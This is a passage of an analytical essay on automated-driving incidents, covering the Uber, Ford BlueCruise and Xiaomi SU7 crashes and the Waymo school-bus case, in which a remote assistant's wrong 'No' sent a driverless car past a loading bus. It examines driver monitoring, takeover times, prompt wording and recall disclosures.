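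The case against the operator is strong. Uber banned phone use, and she had put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, so this was more than a gradual loss of concentration during a dull drive. The agency nevertheless calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes a deliberate choice sound almost involuntary. Complacency could still help explain the choice, since she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

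Uber can be faulted for relying on one person to do something people are known to do badly. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two to one, which let it run more vehicles. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also had good reason to expect phone use, because it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

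Uber had also disabled a safeguard that did not depend on the operator. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have performed worse.

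Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He saw complacency in the operator and in the managers who decided a second person was unnecessary because testing was going well.

The operator seriously breached her duty, but Uber was better placed to foresee that some operators would behave this way and to limit the harm. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software, and in its simulation the new version recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That would have prevented the crash even if the operator had still been watching a show.

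### Two Ford drivers who did not respond at all

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Three people in the other vehicles died. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

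In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, the car's record of where the driver was looking establishes that he was distracted. In the 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, while the car travelled about 167 metres. He had been following directions to a charging station, and the NTSB concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted him.

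The car's driver-monitoring system nevertheless rated him as attentive and gave no alert in those 5 seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for 5 seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could keep looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 without ever getting an alert, even though their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system also detect short distractions that add up over a longer period.

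The driver was also the only reliable safeguard against a stopped car at that speed. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore vehicles it had never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Ford told investigators it would not expect its emergency braking to activate in such conditions either. Yet hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit, so even a driver who had read the whole manual could have expected the car to slow down.

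Another car had swerved out of the lane moments earlier to avoid the stationary vehicle. That car may have blocked the Ford driver's view until then, so it is uncertain how much time an attentive driver would have had to respond.

In the Philadelphia crash, distraction is suspected but not established. The driver was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction that was "likely" due to a phone. Ford's monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence of where her attention was. Because alcohol was also involved, the crash is poor evidence of how much harm distraction does on its own. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial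 date set.

### A warning about two seconds before impact

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui, China, and caught fire. All three students in the car died. The car had been driving at 116 km/h with its Level 2 navigation system on. 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, a newspaper report, give the timeline that Xiaomi published:

| Time | Event |
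|---|---|
| 22:28:17 | The car gave a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took over, steering left with the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steered slightly right with the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier |

上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) puts the time from warning to impact at 2 to 4 seconds. It was probably close to 2, because the warning came about 64 metres from the obstacle, according to *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025). A car covers that distance in 2.0 seconds at 116 km/h, or in about 2.2 seconds if it slows steadily from that speed to the reported impact speed of 97 km/h.

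No driver could realistically have stopped in that distance. A car braking very hard, at 9 m/s², needs about 58 metres to stop from 116 km/h, which leaves 6 metres, or 0.2 seconds, to react. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to take over, the average in the studies pooled by Zhang and colleagues, would have needed a warning about 4.5 seconds ahead to stop.

The SU7's driver took over about a second after the warning, which is fast by the standards of those studies. If about 32 metres remained at that point, the car would still have hit the barrier at roughly 77 km/h under full braking. Steering might have offered a better chance, but only if the driver saw at once where the diverted lane went.

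Whether the driver was distracted is unknown. The distraction alert came 16 minutes before the crash and the instruction to hold the wheel more than 7 minutes before, so neither shows what she was doing when the obstacle warning came. Her quick response afterwards doesn't rule out earlier inattention, because an attentive driver might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them and slowed down without a warning. Police had published no findings when 上观新闻 reported on the crash in April 2025.

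The same report describes a professional tester who did act before his car made a mistake. At 90 km/h, he saw a damaged "slow" sign whose remaining red lights the software might mistake for a traffic signal, and he had his foot over the accelerator before the car reacted. When it braked hard, he overrode it almost immediately and avoided a possible rear-end collision. He could do this because he was watching the road and knew better than most owners what kinds of mistakes such software makes.

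### Responsibility when the warning comes late

In *小米SU7事故后* (2025), industry specialists told 南方都市报 that the driver remains responsible in a Level 2 car such as the SU7. But they said Chinese rules did not specify how to divide responsibility between a system that requests a takeover and a driver who fails to respond in time.

A driver who ignores a clear warning for 10 seconds has plainly failed to do their part, but this is much harder to say of someone who responds within a second to a warning that comes 2 seconds before impact. In the second case, it is fairer to ask whether the driver should have seen the hazard without the warning, which we cannot judge from the takeover time. Taking over also does not make the driver the sole cause of a crash, even if the automation is technically off at impact.

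Xiaomi said that the SU7's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals, according to 南方都市报. Some of these are among the objects a car is most likely to meet at roadworks. If the company leaves such hazards to the driver, it has a strong reason to make sure the driver knows this and is watching.

Investigators also need records that don't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Xiaomi supplied the timeline of its own car's crash, and one expert quoted by 南方都市报 proposed that carmakers upload takeover times and emergency-braking records to an independent third party. In the United States, no federal rule requires cars to record what their Level 2 systems were doing. The NTSB found that in the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored forward-camera images and obstacle detections recorded nothing about the collision.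 Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum.

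## A wrong answer from a remote assistant: the Waymo school-bus case

None of the cars in those crashes asked the driver to identify anything. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a question to a remote assistant. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

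### What happened in Austin

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it was about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The westbound bus had stopped in the right lane with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to wait.

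The Waymo, which had nobody inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

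The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account does not include how long the assistant took to reply, what was on the assistant's screen or how the assistant explains the answer.

### How a Waymo asks for help

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. In 2015, Google obtained a patent on assisted perception, which uses the same basic idea as the perception hand-off.

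Waymo's software decides when to request help from a remote assistant. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected and rewind the recording, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). In most exchanges, the assistant answers a question from the car, such as which lane an odd arrangement of traffic cones closes. In harder cases, the assistant can suggest a path.

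More detail came out after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office published their replies in a collection that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). In Waymo's reply, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, explains that assistants wait in a pool rather than watching over particular cars. They take a request from whichever car sends one, usually spend only seconds on it and return to the pool. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before an assistant answers.

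According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time was available per ride. That could be generous or very tight, depending on how often cars request help.

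### Whether transmission delay could explain the answer

Waymo puts the median delay between car and assistant at about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) lists typical one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds at other companies, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

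Markey's office suggests that the assistant in the Austin case may have received outdated information because of a slow connection. A video feed that had frozen for many seconds could explain the wrong answer, but a short delay is unlikely to. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. It says that the Waymo assistants without one are overseas, and this assistant was in Michigan.

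### Why the car acted on a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. McNamara gives the example of a Waymo that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

The assurance is more convincing for suggested paths than for answers to questions. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist regardless of what the assistant recommends. But a car asks what something is because its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. Detecting pedestrians would still help it avoid hitting a child, but would not establish that the law required it to wait.

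The car could still have treated the two answers differently, because a wrong "Yes" would have delayed it, while the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm a "No" before a stopped car moves off, though this would add some delay and need more staff. In the pedestrian system tested by Kuribayashi and colleagues, one wrong response could also cancel the car's caution.

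Waymo says that its assistants give advice and its software does all the driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman replies that a person who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has taken over part of the driving task, and he cites an earlier Waymo mishap in which an assistant did this. Waymo's distinction is a reasonable way to describe who steers and brakes, but it is much less useful for deciding who caused an error, because in Austin the assistant's one-word answer was apparently enough to set the car moving.

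### How the assistant differed from a distracted driver

A driver who looks up from a film may have a few seconds to respond, while the assistant in Michigan had as long as the children took to board. Even a wrong answer would have done no harm if it had come very late, because the bus would have retracted its stop arms by then and the car could have gone.

Nobody has reported a distractor task either. McNamara told Markey that Waymo strictly prohibits personal electronic devices on the operations floor. The assistant may still have been thinking about something else, but there is no evidence of it. People can misidentify objects without being distracted, as players in the Berkeley game occasionally did.

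Like a driver who has been reading, the assistant had not been following the road. Assistants join a scene partway through and may have been looking at a street in another city moments before. A driver in the car could have turned to look for children at the kerb. The assistant could have rewound the video to see the bus pull up and extend its stop arms, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

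### What could have produced the "No"

The picture may have been misleading. The three cars that passed between the bus and the Waymo could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The red lights were strobing, so a brief look could have fallen between flashes. At Ulm, people also could not identify a flashing traffic light from a still picture. Live video should help, but only if the assistant watches for long enough and the connection is good.

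The prompt combines two questions, whether the object is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could answer either. "Active signals" is also vague, since it does not mention the stop arms, and someone in a hurry might take it to mean turn signals. The information needed was whether the car had to stay where it was, but the prompt's wording did not address this directly.

Four cars had illegally driven past the bus by the time the assistant replied. Drivers usually stop for a school bus that is loading, as the law requires, so anyone who saw the cars pass could have reasonably but wrongly concluded that this one was not.

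The assistant could have rushed the answer because of workload. McNamara wrote that Waymo measures assistants on correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason to be quick as well as careful. Demand can also rise suddenly. Stanford CIS discussed the risk of requests exceeding remote-assistance capacity during a December 2025 outage that left traffic signals dark. There is no sign of unusual demand on the morning of the Austin incident, but Waymo has not published the figures.

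Habit is harder to notice because it can look like competence. Suppose assistants receive this prompt 1,000 times and the right answer is "No" 950 times, because most of the buses are parked or have their lights off. An assistant who always pressed "No" would be fast and right 95% of the time, but would send cars past all 50 buses they should have stopped for. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after finding a mistake, but it reviews only a sample of events, so it could miss some mistakes.

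Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Picture | Other assistants also answer "No" when shown the same recording at the same quality |
| Wording | Errors become rarer when the same recording comes with two separate, plainer questions |
| Other cars passing | Errors become rarer when the passing cars are edited out but the view of the bus stays the same |
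| Workload | Errors rise when the queue is long or the assistant has just handled many requests |
| Habit | Assistants often answer "No" within a second or so, and most of their errors are missed signals |

The assistant's own explanation would help too, though people do not always know why they made a quick decision. The assistant could also have pressed the wrong button by accident, and a log of attempts to correct the answer might show this. Several causes could have combined, since a long run of correct "No" answers would make an assistant more willing to accept a poor picture.

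One incident can't show how often each of these things happens, but Waymo's records might, since McNamara wrote that the company logs every interaction between an assistant and a car. NHTSA requested much of the relevant material about six weeks before the Austin incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for all video of remote assistance in earlier school-bus incidents, and to explain what role assistants play around stopped buses and how the company designs changes to their interface.

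### What the companies would not disclose

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles need help. Motional came closest, reporting that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. But that doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

McNamara argued that the raw number of requests does not matter in judging the software, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection, but it does not apply to the figures needed to judge how safe the arrangement is, which are the number of answers that cars acted on and the share of those answers that were wrong.

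Markey had also asked about every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. In a letter dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo said this was confidential business information and declined to include it in a letter that might become public. The NTSB published the remote assistant's answer two weeks later. Motional said it had never had a crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part.

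Waymo disclosed that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, had audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often trained assistants give wrong answers.

In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He was also preparing legislation on where assistants work, their qualifications, acceptable delays and what companies must report. Rules on location, licences and delay would probably not have prevented the Austin error, because the assistant was in the United States and the car was standing still. Reporting requirements would be more useful, particularly if they covered wrong answers that didn't lead to a crash.

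### The software error behind the December 2025 recall

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the assistant's mistake, and at least some of those incidents had a different cause. Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December.

Waymo designs its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, some cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted.

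Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before the recall. Waymo attributed 12 citations and no collisions to the error. The citations were all from between 25 September and 14 November.

In the failure described in the recall, the car yielded to the bus but then made a bad decision about what to do next. In January, the car stopped, stayed stopped and asked for help, and the remote assistant made the error. The repair makes a car prioritize staying still for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. That would help little if the software had accepted an answer that the signals were off, which is probably what happened in Austin.

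Human error was only part of the cause of the January incident. Waymo also chose the wording of the prompt and allowed one answer to override the car's caution. Better training for assistants would not change either choice.

### Waymo's defence and its critics' reply

Waymo mainly argues that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also told regulators that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

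The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which he wrote before the NTSB published its preliminary report. He counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also argues that a person who committed dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

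Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. The Austin district's transport director told School Transportation News that the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before it fitted cameras to its buses. The five other vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January are an example.

These totals are not enough to check either side's comparison, because Waymo operates far fewer cars in Austin than there are human drivers. A fair check would also need the number of times Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked the company for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in its information request. The two claims also cover different periods, since Waymo was describing its updated software and Koopman was judging the record up to the time he wrote.

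Waymo's overall safety record is a good reason not to take all its cars off the road over this problem, but a weaker reason for refusing to pause driving near schools for a few hours a day. Little of the overall safety benefit would have been lost, and the pause would have protected children from both kinds of failure while Waymo worked out which was responsible.

### The federal recall query of November 2026

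The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January 2026 that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another in Austin on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem it was meant to fix. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA will assess the repair and try to determine what caused the later incidents.

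Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or a witness catches it. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have automated enforcement cameras.

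The timing of the incidents does not by itself prove that the software repair failed. Some of the later ones may resemble the 12 January incident, in which a car stopped correctly and then acted on an assistant's wrong answer. Others may have come from the old error in a new form or from a different software error. Waymo's logs should show, for each incident, whether the car had asked an assistant and what the assistant replied.
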